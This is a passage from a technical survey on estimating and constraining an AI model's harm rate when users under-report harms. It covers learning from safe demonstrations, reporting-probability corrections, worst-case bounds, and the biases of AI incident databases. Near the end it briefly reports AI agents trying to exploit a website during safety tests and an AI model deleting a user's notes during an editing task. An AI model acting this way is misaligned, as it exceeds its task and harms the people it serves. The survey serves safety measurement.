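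A ratio can sometimes show that the assistant is over budget. Suppose the budget allows harm in 1.5% of business sessions, and business users recorded harm in 0.4%. Home users recorded harm in 1% of sessions, so their true rate is at least 1%. The true business rate is twice the home rate, so it is at least 2%, which is over budget. This kind of argument cannot show that the assistant is within budget. If the budget were 5%, the true business rate of 4% would meet it, but the log and the ratio would fit any business rate from 2% to 67%.

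## Learning the limits from behaviour known to be safe

Most of the corrections so far start from recorded harms, so they miss harms that nobody reports. The email assistant's method C, which moves messages to a hidden folder, causes harms of this kind. Another group of methods starts with examples of safe behaviour and treats everything else in the log as unlabelled. The program then learns to stay close to the safe examples. If no safe example uses method C, the program will avoid it, even though nobody has complained.

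Learning limits from behaviour known to be safe is PU learning with the classes swapped, so "positive" means safe and the harmful examples are mixed into the unlabeled data. Much of this work comes from robotics. An expert can easily show a robot how to reach across a table, but would struggle to write down how close it may come to every kind of glass.

### From demonstrations to a forbidden region

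Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a constraint from a handful of demonstrations. They assume that the reward is known, that every demonstrated state is safe, and that the expert earned nearly as much reward as the rules allow. A robot that earns clearly more has therefore probably broken a rule. Their method repeats four steps:

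1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the constraint learned so far, and run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
2. Keep only the runs that earned more than the demonstrations, with an allowance for an imperfect expert. If staff clear 90 messages an hour and the allowance is 10%, a run that clears 120 counts as 108 and stays in. A run that clears 95 counts as 85.5 and drops out.
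3. Pick out the suspicious states. Even a run that breaks a rule passes through many safe states, so the method measures how far each state is from the nearest demonstrated ones, and labels it infeasible if the distance is above a threshold. It then adds the state in each run that is closest to those already labeled, because the true boundary may lie nearer to the demonstrations.
4. Train a classifier to separate the demonstrated states from the infeasible ones. The infeasible states from earlier rounds stay in the training data so that the classifier does not forget regions the policy has stopped visiting.

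*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, assumes that every safe state has the same chance f of being labelled. This is constant reporting applied to safe behaviour, and it moves the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.5f, as in Elkan and Noto's correction. An expert who always takes the same route around an obstacle breaks this assumption. The distance rule avoids the assumption but requires every state to be strictly safe or strictly unsafe, and the assistant's method B is neither because it does harm in 4% of uses.

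In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching some tall cylinders, and the method learned from ten demonstrations. The resulting policy broke the true constraint in 0.47% of its steps. The classifier marked 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was actually forbidden, so the marked region was about twice as large as it should have been. In another test, the method had to infer a speed limit for the arm from 30 demonstrations. The resulting policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for an established alternative.

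The size of the forbidden region depends heavily on the distance threshold. At a threshold of zero, nearly everything outside the demonstrations becomes forbidden. Infinitely many constraints fit the demonstrations equally well, so the user cannot infer the right threshold from them and has to choose it.

The method must also run its policy, at least in a simulator, and simulating the people who use an email assistant is much harder than simulating a robot arm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, 2026) avoids risky exploration by learning a model of how the system moves. It uses the model to generate behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward, and treats that behaviour as synthetic examples of rule-breaking.

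### Combining safe runs with fast ones

*DexDICE* learns from a fixed log without a simulator. It uses a few runs that are safe but perhaps slow, a few that earn high rewards but may be unsafe, and a large unlabeled log. The program should behave as much like the fast runs as possible while taking only actions that the safe runs support. With d(s, a) for the share of time a policy spends taking action a in situation s, the problem is

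make d as close as possible to d_fast, with d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_safe(s, a) = 0

This safe-support constraint limits where the policy can act but not how often. If the careful driver took a safe shortcut once, the program is allowed to take it every time. Older methods pull the whole policy towards the safe runs, so the policy also picks up their slowness.

To find the safe region, DexDICE treats the log as a mixture, in which η is the share of safe behaviour:

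d_log = η · d_safe + (1 − η) · d_unsafe

Dividing by d_safe and rearranging gives

d_unsafe / d_safe = [1/(1 − η)] · (d_log / d_safe) − η/(1 − η)

A classifier trained to distinguish the safe runs from the log can estimate d_log/d_safe. η is hard to find, but the right-hand side rises with d_log/d_safe whatever η is, so actions can be ranked without knowing it. DexDICE scores each step by d_safe/d_log and sets the threshold to reject about 1% of the steps in the safe runs.

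When harm is rare, the ranking depends on very small differences in the ratio d_log/d_safe. If 98% of behaviour is safe, a ratio of 0.98 means that an action never appears among the harms, and a ratio of 1 means that it is as common among the harms as among the safe cases. A 2% error in the estimated ratio could hide that difference.

The formula also assumes that the safe runs are a random sample of all safe behaviour. Any safe behaviour that careful demonstrators leave out counts as unsafe. The paper's safety proof accordingly defines the unsafe region as everything in the log that the safe runs don't cover.

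The researchers tested DexDICE on the 38 DSRL tasks with ten safe runs and ten fast ones. It stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

They also used the test to check their argument against estimating costs. Recovering a cost label for every step of a mixed log, they argue, is a hard PU problem, so the labels will be unreliable. They made reward and cost labels by applying thresholds to DexDICE's own scores, then gave them to three existing methods: trajectory classification, the Constrained Decision Transformer, and a version of FISOR, which learns the states from which a violation can still be avoided.

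| Method | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with the highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |
| Older method, pulled towards the safe runs | 32 | 9 |
| Trajectory classification, estimated labels | 29 | 9 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, estimated labels | 20 | 8 |
| FISOR, estimated labels | 4 | 4 |

These results support the argument only in part. Trajectory classification with the estimated labels was almost as safe as DexDICE but earned about half the reward. FISOR did very badly with labels from the same source, so estimated labels that are good enough for a cautious method may not be good enough for another. The rewards were also estimates, so errors in the cost labels may not explain the whole difference. DexDICE's main advantage over the older method is also its higher reward, since the older method was safe on one more task.

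An operator used a joystick to record 114 runs on a real wheeled robot, ten of them deliberately fast and ten deliberately careful. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten test trials, took 17 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy that imitated only the careful runs succeeded eight times and took 36 seconds.

### Learning from a few bad runs

A company may have some reported failures but no runs that anyone has checked and found safe. *SafeMIL* learns from such data without treating the unlabeled runs as safe. It draws groups of runs, called bags, from the reported failures and from the unlabeled log, then trains a cost model to give the bag of failures a higher total cost than the unlabeled bag.

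Comparing single runs would often be misleading, because the unlabeled run might be just as bad. If α is the share of acceptable runs in the log, the chance that a bag of K runs contains at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^K

If only 5% of unlabeled runs are acceptable (α = 5%), a bag of 128 still contains at least one acceptable run 99.9% of the time. The program then imitates the unlabeled log, giving much less weight to runs with a high predicted cost.

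The researchers used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabeled ones for each of six tasks. The table shows how far the average cost was above that of a policy trained on the true costs and rewards:

| Task | SafeMIL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Reaching goals | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 39.2 | 4.8 |
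| Pressing buttons | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL was much safer on four tasks and worse on the other two. The data made the problem easier than a real log would, because each run came from either the lowest or the highest quarter by safety cost. For the walker, the two groups averaged 12 and 325.

OSIL, a related method by Burnwal and colleagues, allows for runs anywhere in between. It trains its cost model to rank each bad run as costlier than a run from the mixed log, and to represent steps from the same short stretch of a run similarly. The policy learns to imitate the log, with a penalty for predicted future cost that grows if the policy chooses costlier actions than the log contains. Across six tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative.

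Bias in the reports still affects both approaches. In the earlier comparison of methods A and B, A accounted for only half the log but five in six of the recorded harms. A cost model trained to rank bad examples above ordinary ones would therefore rate A as riskier, although B actually does twice as much harm. The learned cost is also only a relative score, so it is not comparable with a budget such as harm in 2.5% of uses.

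### Turning a written rule into missing examples

Some logs contain no violations, perhaps because a supervisor stopped every dangerous run in time. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, is designed for these logs. A robot rolling quickly towards a wall has not broken any rule yet, but it may already be unable to brake in time. The paper calls such states "safe-but-infeasible". A learner that has never seen a violation treats them like any other safe state.

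PROCO creates the missing examples as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the safety rule in plain words and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. From these it writes a cost function that marks states as safe or unsafe.
2. The method tests the function on up to 100 known unsafe examples, all of which it should catch. The share of the safe log that it flags must also fall within a chosen range. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
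3. A second model learns from the log how situations develop. It simulates short continuations with some random variation in the actions, and the method keeps those that end in a violation.
4. The learner uses the simulated violations, together with the log relabeled by the cost function, to work out which states lead to trouble.

The extra strictness in the first step compensates for errors in the second model. If the cost function flags states near a violation, the simulation needs fewer steps to reach a flagged state, so its errors have less time to build up.

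The researchers removed all the unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated tasks, apart from 100 examples per task for testing the cost function. They then trained three existing methods with and without PROCO. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe:

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
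| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Plain imitation of these logs was also unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of 4.4. A program can therefore stay close to a log without violations and still be unsafe. PROCO greatly improved safety, but the three methods lost between half and nearly three quarters of their reward.

The policies were much less safe when the researchers left out the simulated continuations, the instruction to be strict, or the test of the cost function. They were also less safe when the language model was DeepSeek R1 rather than GPT o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave similar results.

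PROCO has an advantage for logs with under-reporting, because a written rule can flag a harmful session that no user reported. But the log may lack the facts the rule depends on, such as whether the user needed a deleted message. The second step also assumes the log is clean. Suppose the operator of the email assistant accepted a cost function only if it flagged at most 1% of the 9,950 unmarked sessions. A perfect function would fail because it would correctly flag 150 of them, or 1.5%. To pass, the next version would have to miss about a third of these hidden harms.

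### When "safe" means that nobody complained

All the methods that learn from safe examples assume that those examples are safe. The guarantee in *DexDICE* requires the safe set to be "uncontaminated", though the set need not cover all safe behaviour. A company could easily break this condition by treating every session without a complaint as safe.

Suppose all 200 harmful sessions in the email log came from one action, emptying the archive, which always does harm. Users reported 50 of them. The table compares the scores d_safe/d_log for a safe set that staff have checked and one that contains every unmarked session:

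| | Staff checked every session | Nobody complained |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the safe set | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| Of these, sessions that emptied the archive | 0 | 150 |
| Score for emptying the archive | 0 | 0.75 |
| Score for everything else | 1.02 | 1.01 |

With the checked set, any threshold above zero forbids emptying the archive. With the unmarked set, a threshold meant to reject the lowest-scoring 1% of sessions allows it. Sessions that empty the archive make up 1.5% of that set and all have the same score, so the threshold equals that score, and DexDICE accepts anything that reaches the threshold.

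Raising the rejected share to 2% would fix this example, but an operator who doesn't know how many harms are hidden can't tell whether 2% is enough. The gap between the scores also shrinks as users report fewer harms. An action that always does harm scores 1 − e times as much as one that never does, where e is the reporting probability. If users report 5% of the harms, the ratio is 0.95. On eleven DSRL tasks, DexDICE's classifier ranked a safe step above an unsafe one only 64% to 95% of the time, so it could easily miss such a small gap. If nobody reports the harm, the scores are equal and no threshold can separate them.

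In a simulated test with 200 safe runs, the researchers replaced some with unsafe ones, and DexDICE still kept unsafe behaviour low under moderate contamination. But the effect of contamination depends on how common harm is in the log. If half of a log is unsafe, then even with 20% contamination, unsafe behaviour scores only a quarter as much as safe behaviour and is easy to pick out. In the email log, with just 1.5% contamination, unsafe behaviour scores three quarters as much as safe behaviour, so it is harder to pick out.

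Peng and Billard's distance rule can be even more sensitive to hidden harms. In their robot-arm tests, it compared each state with only the nearest demonstrated state, so one hidden harm among the demonstrations would prevent the method from labeling anything close to it as infeasible. Adding more unchecked demonstrations makes it more likely that they include such a harm. If a harm occurs in one unmarked session in a thousand, ten sessions have a 1% chance of including it and 5,000 have a 99% chance.

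A small safe set is easier to check. Reviewers could go through ten runs in detail and ask the users what happened, which they could not do for thousands of sessions.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

Small sets of behaviour known to be safe tend to produce constraints that are too restrictive. If the staff who demonstrate the email assistant only delete newsletters one at a time, the program will learn to avoid bulk deletions, even harmless ones. A constraint learned from under-reported harms is too permissive, because it allows whatever nobody has complained about.

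To compare the two, imagine that the assistant can take 1,000 kinds of action, of which 950 are harmless and 50 always do harm. Users have reported 15 of the harmful kinds, and staff have demonstrated 300 of the harmless ones:

| | Forbid what users reported | Allow what staff demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds allowed | 985 | 300 |
| Harmful kinds allowed | 35 | 0 |
| Harmless kinds forbidden | 0 | 650 |

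The restrictive error is usually easier to notice, since users know immediately when an assistant refuses an ordinary request. But an assistant that refuses two thirds of harmless requests is of little use, and its owner may loosen the constraint without checking what it then allows.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) scores each action by combining its expected reward with the estimated safety of the situation. The program can then depart from the demonstrations when the expected reward is large enough. This recovers some useful behaviour but may also allow unsafe steps.

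Better demonstrations can reduce the restriction without that risk. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and end points for the next demonstration that are probably safe but as close as possible to a suspected unsafe point, so that the expert's shortest safe route passes along the edge of the forbidden region. For the email assistant, this would mean asking staff to demonstrate bulk deletions that are probably fine, instead of deleting another newsletter.

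Reviewers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. In the example with 1,000 kinds of action, the reports identify 15 as harmful and the demonstrations identify 300 as safe. The other 685 include all 35 of the unreported harmful kinds, so reviewers should check those 685 first.

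## Choosing a policy with corrected or uncertain harm rates

Learning from safe examples doesn't require knowing how often people report harm. But it also gives no estimate of how much harm the policy will do, so nobody can check the policy against a budget such as harm in 2.5% of uses. Checking it requires the reporting probability, e(x). An engineer who knows e(x) exactly can correct the logged harm rates, and one who knows only a range can check whether every value in it leads to the same choice of policy.

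### Correcting the cost column

If each harm costs 1, the correction replaces every entry z in the cost column with z/e(x). A recorded harm then counts 1/e(x) times, and an unmarked interaction still counts as 0. With h(x) for the true chance of harm, the mean of the new entry is

E[z/e(x)] = e(x) · h(x) / e(x) = h(x)

Bekker and colleagues' correction for classifiers uses the same weight, but it also subtracts the hidden harms from the harmless examples. That subtraction is unnecessary here because a harmless interaction has zero cost. The correction also fixes the predicted costs of earlier steps, because those predictions include the costs of later steps.

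Dividing by e makes the estimate noisier. The variance of z/e is h/e − h², compared with h − h² if users reported every harm. For B, where h is 4% and e is 5%, each recorded harm counts twenty times and the variance is about 21 times as large. The 50,000 logged uses of B therefore give an estimate only about as precise as 2,400 uses would with full reporting.

The weights help only learners that average costs. A filter that discards every session with a recorded harm would discard the same sessions whether their costs were 1 or 20, and would leave the unreported harms in the data.

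The closest published method comes from recommender systems, where users often don't look at items low on the page, so the log contains no reactions to those items. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, prove that ignoring this lowers the estimated reward by the average of each reward times its chance of going unobserved. For harm, the equivalent shortfall is h(1 − e), which is 3.8 of B's 4 percentage points. They also prove that dividing each observed reward by the chance of observing it removes the bias.

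In their simulations with 1,000 logged cases, though, cruder weights, with one average for each position on the page, gave the lowest error. The exact weights were unbiased but very noisy. When the bias was strongest, the cruder weights cut the squared error by 88% compared with no correction for missing rewards. An engineer could likewise use one reporting probability for all message types if the type hardly affects reporting. But averaging over A and B would bring back the multiplier of five that made B look safe.

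Takahashi and colleagues also multiply by a second weight, because a new policy chooses different actions from the old one. Suppose B accounts for only 1,000 of 100,000 logged uses, and the new policy would always use B. Each recorded harm then counts 100 × 20 = 2,000 times. On average the log contains two recorded harms from B, which give the correct rate of 4%. But there is a 41% chance that it contains one or none, giving an estimate of 2% or 0%, both within budget.

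### Choosing with a range

Follow-ups, second lists and audits usually give a range for e. Suppose they show that users report 40–60% of A's harms and 4–7% of B's:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Reporting probability | 40–60% | 4–7% |
| True harm rate | 1.7–2.5% | 2.9–5.0% |
| Break-even reporting probability | 40% | 8% |

A is within the 2.5% budget and B exceeds it at every value in these ranges, so the choice is the same whichever values are correct. The last row is the recorded rate divided by the budget. B is within budget only if users report at least 8% of its harms, and ruling that out is often easier than finding the exact share.

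These figures treat the recorded rates as exact. With 50,000 uses of each method, sampling error extends A's range up to 2.7% and B's down to 2.3%. About 123,000 uses of B would put its whole range above the 2.5% budget. More uses of A would not put its whole range below the budget, because its rate is exactly 2.5% at a reporting probability of 40%. To show that A is within budget using the present log, the operator would have to show that users report at least 44% of its harms.

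A cautious learner divides each recorded harm rate by the low end of the range for the share of harms users report, then picks the highest-reward policy that stays within budget. With the exact rates, the assistant could use B, the riskier method, up to a quarter of the time. With these ranges it can't use B at all, because in the worst case A, the safer method, takes up the whole budget. If an audit showed that users report at least 45% of A's harms, A's worst case would fall to 2.2% (ignoring sampling error), and the assistant could use B 10% of the time.

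### Worst-case bounds

In economics, partial identification means finding every value that the data and assumptions allow when they do not determine a single number. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds on these values, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using them to study AI incident databases.

With no assumption about reporting, the bounds are useless, because every unmarked use of B might have done harm. Assumptions about e narrow the range:

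| What the operator can defend about B | True harm rate | Against a budget of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2–100% | Undecided |
| Users report 1–20% of harms | 1–20% | Undecided |
| Users report 3–10% | 2–6.7% | Undecided |
| Users report 4–7% | 2.9–5% | Over |
| Users report 10–20% | 1–2% | Within |

If the range of estimated harm rates includes the break-even probability, it is too wide to determine which policy to choose, and a longer log doesn't help. This happens easily when people report only a small share of harms, because lowering the assumed reporting rate e from 5% to 3% raises the estimated harm rate by two thirds.

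Other facts can narrow a range without any new information about reporting. If 90% of B's uses deleted only spam, and reviewers agree that deleting spam does no harm, B's harm rate is at most 10%. A reliable count of total harms can also narrow a range. The current ranges are 833–1,250 harms for A and 1,429–2,500 for B. If a second list shows that the two methods caused 3,000 harms in total, B must have caused 1,750–2,167 of them, which narrows its harm rate to 3.5–4.3%.

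The bounds are least reliable for actions with no recorded harm. Suppose method C, which moves messages to a hidden folder, has 50,000 uses and no marks. Its recorded rate is at most 0.006%, with 95% confidence, so C is within budget if users report at least 0.24% of its harms. Reporting may fall below even this low rate, because users who can't find the folder may report none.

### Outcomes that go missing because of their value

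The two deletion methods apply to a single decision. A policy for a longer task makes many decisions, and the harm from one may depend on later ones. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do over a whole sequence of decisions, using a log from a different policy. Two recent papers study what happens when the value of a reward affects whether the log contains it.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider logs that contain no further data on people after they drop out. They prove that an estimate based only on the observed steps is still sound if the recorded history explains who leaves. The estimate can be biased if leaving depends on the unrecorded outcome. They add that no one can tell from the data alone which case applies.

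In one simulation, runs with higher rewards were more likely to end early. With 500 runs, the 95% confidence intervals from the observed steps contained the true value 90% of the time. With 1,000 runs, this fell to 82% because the intervals became narrower but were still centered on the wrong value. Wang and colleagues correct this by weighting each observed step by one over the chance that the person was still in the study. The corrected intervals contained the true value 93–98% of the time.

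They also used 4,490 complete records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed the later part of some records, more often when the patient was alert and so likely to leave intensive care early. For a policy that copied the doctors, the estimated value was 1.08 from the complete data, 0.50 from the remaining steps alone, and 0.99 with the correction. The corrected estimate was still imprecise, with an interval from about 0 to 2.

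To estimate the chance of dropping out, the method needs a "shadow variable", which carries information about the missing outcome but does not itself affect whether the outcome goes missing. An analyst has to find one, and Wang and colleagues used the patient's previous level of consciousness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) instead uses the next situation, which the log already contains. For example, if a patient's next blood test is worse, the missing outcome was probably bad.

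They turn this evidence into a number with a "bridge function", b. For a situation s, action a and next situation s′, its average must equal the reward r whenever the reward is r:

E[b(s, a, s′) | r, s, a] = r

The same idea works for a cost of 0 or 1. Suppose users search for a missing message after 60% of B's harmful deletions and 10% of its harmless ones. The function must then be 1.8 after a search and −0.2 otherwise, because

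- for harmful deletions, 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1
- for harmless deletions, 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0

If users search after 12% of all B's deletions, the average is 0.12 × 1.8 − 0.88 × 0.2 = 4%, which is B's true harm rate. This calculation doesn't use the reporting probability.

Wei and colleagues fit the function on steps with a recorded reward and use it to fill in the rest. They tested it on 13,943 sepsis patients, with improvement in a score for organ failure as the reward. All the rewards were available, so they hid between 20% and 80% of them, mostly the bad ones. This resembles under-reported harm, since the policy looks better than it is. These are the estimated values of one policy:

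| Rewards hidden | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards used | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Inverse weights | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Observed rewards only | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Gaps filled by ordinary prediction | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

The first row changes because the policy lowers doses when the previous reward is missing. The bridge function was by far the best correction, and its estimate was almost exact with 20% of the rewards hidden. With 80% hidden, the estimate was still more than twice the reference value, and the standard error of 0.03 did not reflect this error. Predicting the missing rewards with an ordinary model did worst because the model learned from the remaining rewards, which were mostly good.

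### What would carry over to costs

The largest obstacle is that both methods require knowing which outcomes are missing, and a harm log doesn't record this. An engineer could use reported harms to estimate how often users search after a harmful deletion. The 10% search rate after harmless deletions has to come from examples verified as safe. If the engineer treats all unmarked deletions as harmless, the calculation returns 0.2%, the same as the recorded rate.

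Wei and colleagues also assume that, given the situation, action and reward, the next situation is independent of whether the reward is recorded. They consider this reasonable in medicine, where recording usually depends on the patient's present condition. The assumption is doubtful for complaints, because a user who searches for a message and finds it gone is more likely to report the loss. If only users who search ever report, searches follow 100% of reported harms, and the engineer uses that figure instead of 60%. B's estimated harm rate then falls to 2.2%, which is within budget. A complaint can also change what happens next, for example if support staff restore the message.

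Two other assumptions carry over more easily, but only for some harms. First, the next situation must contain enough information to distinguish the possible costs. A search may distinguish harm from no harm, but not a lost newsletter from a lost contract. Second, every level of cost must have some chance of being recorded, which rules out harms like C's that nobody reports.

Wang and colleagues' method would suit a different gap, where users stop using the assistant after a bad experience. The log shows that they left, so the engineer at least knows where the data end. For harms in sessions that continue normally, the next situation is useful extra evidence, but the engineer needs an audit sample to calibrate it.

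### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming avoid the reporting probability by drawing 200 runs at random from the log and asking whether each one went over budget. Since chance alone decides which runs to judge, it doesn't matter which harms people report. Their method first gives every run a safety score, learned from comparisons of short clips, and then works down the ranking:

1. Select the 15% of runs with the best scores. About 30 of the 200 judged runs will be among them.
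2. Suppose that just over 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, and calculate the chance of finding as few unsafe ones among the 30 as the judgments show. In a large log, the chance of finding four or fewer is 9.8%.
3. If the chance is 10% or less, certify the selection and test a larger one, up to the best 70% of runs. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
4. If the first test fails, refuse to certify. Use a cautious estimate of the share of safe runs to decide how many to keep, and report that the selection has no certificate.
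5. Train a policy to imitate the selected runs.

The test is exact because it uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a pool of known size. The chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%, however poor the safety score is, though a poor score leads to more refusals. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times in each of many settings, the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%.

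The chance that a particular certificate is wrong is at most 10% divided by the share of draws that produce one, so it can exceed 10%. For one navigation task, 65% of draws produced a certificate, which gives a limit of 15%, and about 7% of those certificates were wrong. For a simulated ant robot, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The method can estimate the share of draws that produce a certificate from the same 200 judgments, but the estimate is too high when certificates are rare.

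The guarantee also covers only the training data. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the limit, but the policy trained to imitate them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to find out how safe they were. Across the fifteen tasks, they estimated a 22% chance that a run goes over budget, compared with 63% for policies that imitate the whole log.

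The policies were within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but only four tasks received a certificate, partly because the method counts a run with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. Another reason is the small sample. A selection that is 20% unsafe meets the limit, but it would fail a test on 30 runs about three quarters of the time. Reaching a 50% chance of a certificate took 140 judgments for one navigation task and 1,064 for another that was closer to the limit. Six of the fourteen tasks in this analysis had no selection below the limit, so extra judgments would not have helped on those six.

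The method was clearly right to refuse on two tasks, which it did every time. Even a policy that imitated only the truly safe runs went over budget on them. In such cases, the log doesn't contain the behaviour that a safe policy needs.

Rare harms require many more judgments. Suppose the operator of the email assistant wants the same 90% confidence that at most 1% of the selected sessions did harm. Reviewers would have to judge 230 of those sessions and find no harm in any of them. If the selection is 15% of the log, they would have to judge about 1,500 sessions drawn at random from the whole log to reach 230 selected ones.

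All of this assumes that reviewers judge every run correctly, but human reviewers would miss some harms. If they recognise 80% of unsafe runs, a selection that is 31% unsafe looks 25% unsafe. An operator who can show that reviewers catch at least 80% could restore the original guarantee by lowering the test limit from 25% to 20%.

### When to correct, bound, audit or refuse

These results suggest a procedure for each action a policy might use, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. The first step is to divide the action's recorded harm rate by the budget, which gives the break-even reporting probability.

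- **Correct** the costs with z/e(x) if the operator set the reporting probability by design, for example by reviewing a random 50% of uses, or has measured it closely. The action also needs enough recorded harms that sampling error alone can't move it across the budget.
- **Bound** the harm rate if only a range for e is available. If the whole range is above break-even, allow the action, but charge it the cost at the low end of the range. If the whole range is below break-even, exclude it.
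- **Audit** the action if break-even falls inside the range, or if the action has no recorded harms. Checking a random 1,000 uses of B would give a harm rate of about 4% ± 1.2 points without any estimate of e. It makes sense to begin with actions that earn a lot of reward, because the result is most likely to change the policy.
- **Refuse** if the audit leaves the answer open, or if reviewers can't recognise the harm from the log. The operator can then leave the action out of the policy or make the assistant ask the user first. Method C belongs here until someone has checked with users what they lost in the hidden folder.

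## Correcting AI incident databases

An operator can audit its own log because the log includes the uses that nobody complained about. A public database of AI incidents contains only published failures, so it has no ordinary uses to sample and doesn't show how often people used a system without trouble. These databases are still the broadest public record of AI harm, and journalists sometimes treat their totals as a measure of risk.

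### What the databases contain

The editors of the AI Incident Database group news articles and other published reports into numbered incidents. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, according to the database's front page. The report of incident 1828 came from the victim, the research organisation Epoch AI, which published an account of AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another company's safety tests.

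Which incidents enter the database depends partly on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and then searched back through the local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. Entries can also be added years after the incident. A batch that the AI Incident Database (2026) described earlier in the year included Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024.

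The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes events from a news service, and an AI model labels and summarises them. On 10 November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, including warnings about the future, such as a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both databases with a third, removed the OECD entries without actual harm and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor.

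One OECD entry resembles the email assistant example. Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task, and the professor later recovered them. News outlets will not report most deletions like this one.

### Three numbers in one count

Let N be the number of times people use a kind of system, h the harm per use, and e the chance that a harm ends up in the database. Then, on average,

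recorded incidents = N · h · e

In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, as a sign that the potential for harm had become clearer. The same rise fits very different histories:

| | Use | Harm per use | Chance of being reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems become more dangerous | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| People use them more | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
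| More use, safer systems, more attention | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |

The OECD monitor also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and reports that this share has fallen. But the share doesn't measure harm per use, because news coverage of AI can grow faster or slower than its use.

### Adjusting for delay, use and publicity

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the three numbers with methods from disease surveillance. It applies up to three corrections, depending on the kind of incident.

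Reporting delays make recent months look quieter than they were. If a database usually has 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, an analyst can divide the latest count by 0.4, so ten incidents become 25. For deepfakes since 2021, 97.7% of recorded incidents had a report within four months, so only the last four months needed correcting. This correction doesn't account for incidents that are never reported, because the 97.7% is a share of those that eventually were.

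Editors cause a further delay, since they may add an incident to the AI Incident Database months after the first report is published. The chart of reporting lag in the database's *Apps and Summaries* leaves out this delay because it stops at the first published report.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million reported miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Not all of the incidents happened in California, so the two figures don't cover quite the same driving. Over the four years studied, the raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

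Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so as a stand-in the researchers used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub. They gave older stars less weight. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, but the risk adjusted for stars was about average because the number of stars had increased so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really fallen or only appeared to because of the growth in stars.

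**Publicity.** The deepfake analysis also adjusted for Google searches for the word. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The adjustment may also remove real harm from the estimate, since people probably search more when deepfakes are doing more damage. The self-driving car analysis made no such adjustment, on the grounds that spikes in coverage are short.

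After these corrections, deepfake risk rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high. The increase appeared under every setting the researchers tried. But every version started from the same published reports, so a lasting change in what journalists cover could produce the same increase.

### Testing the press record against compulsory reports

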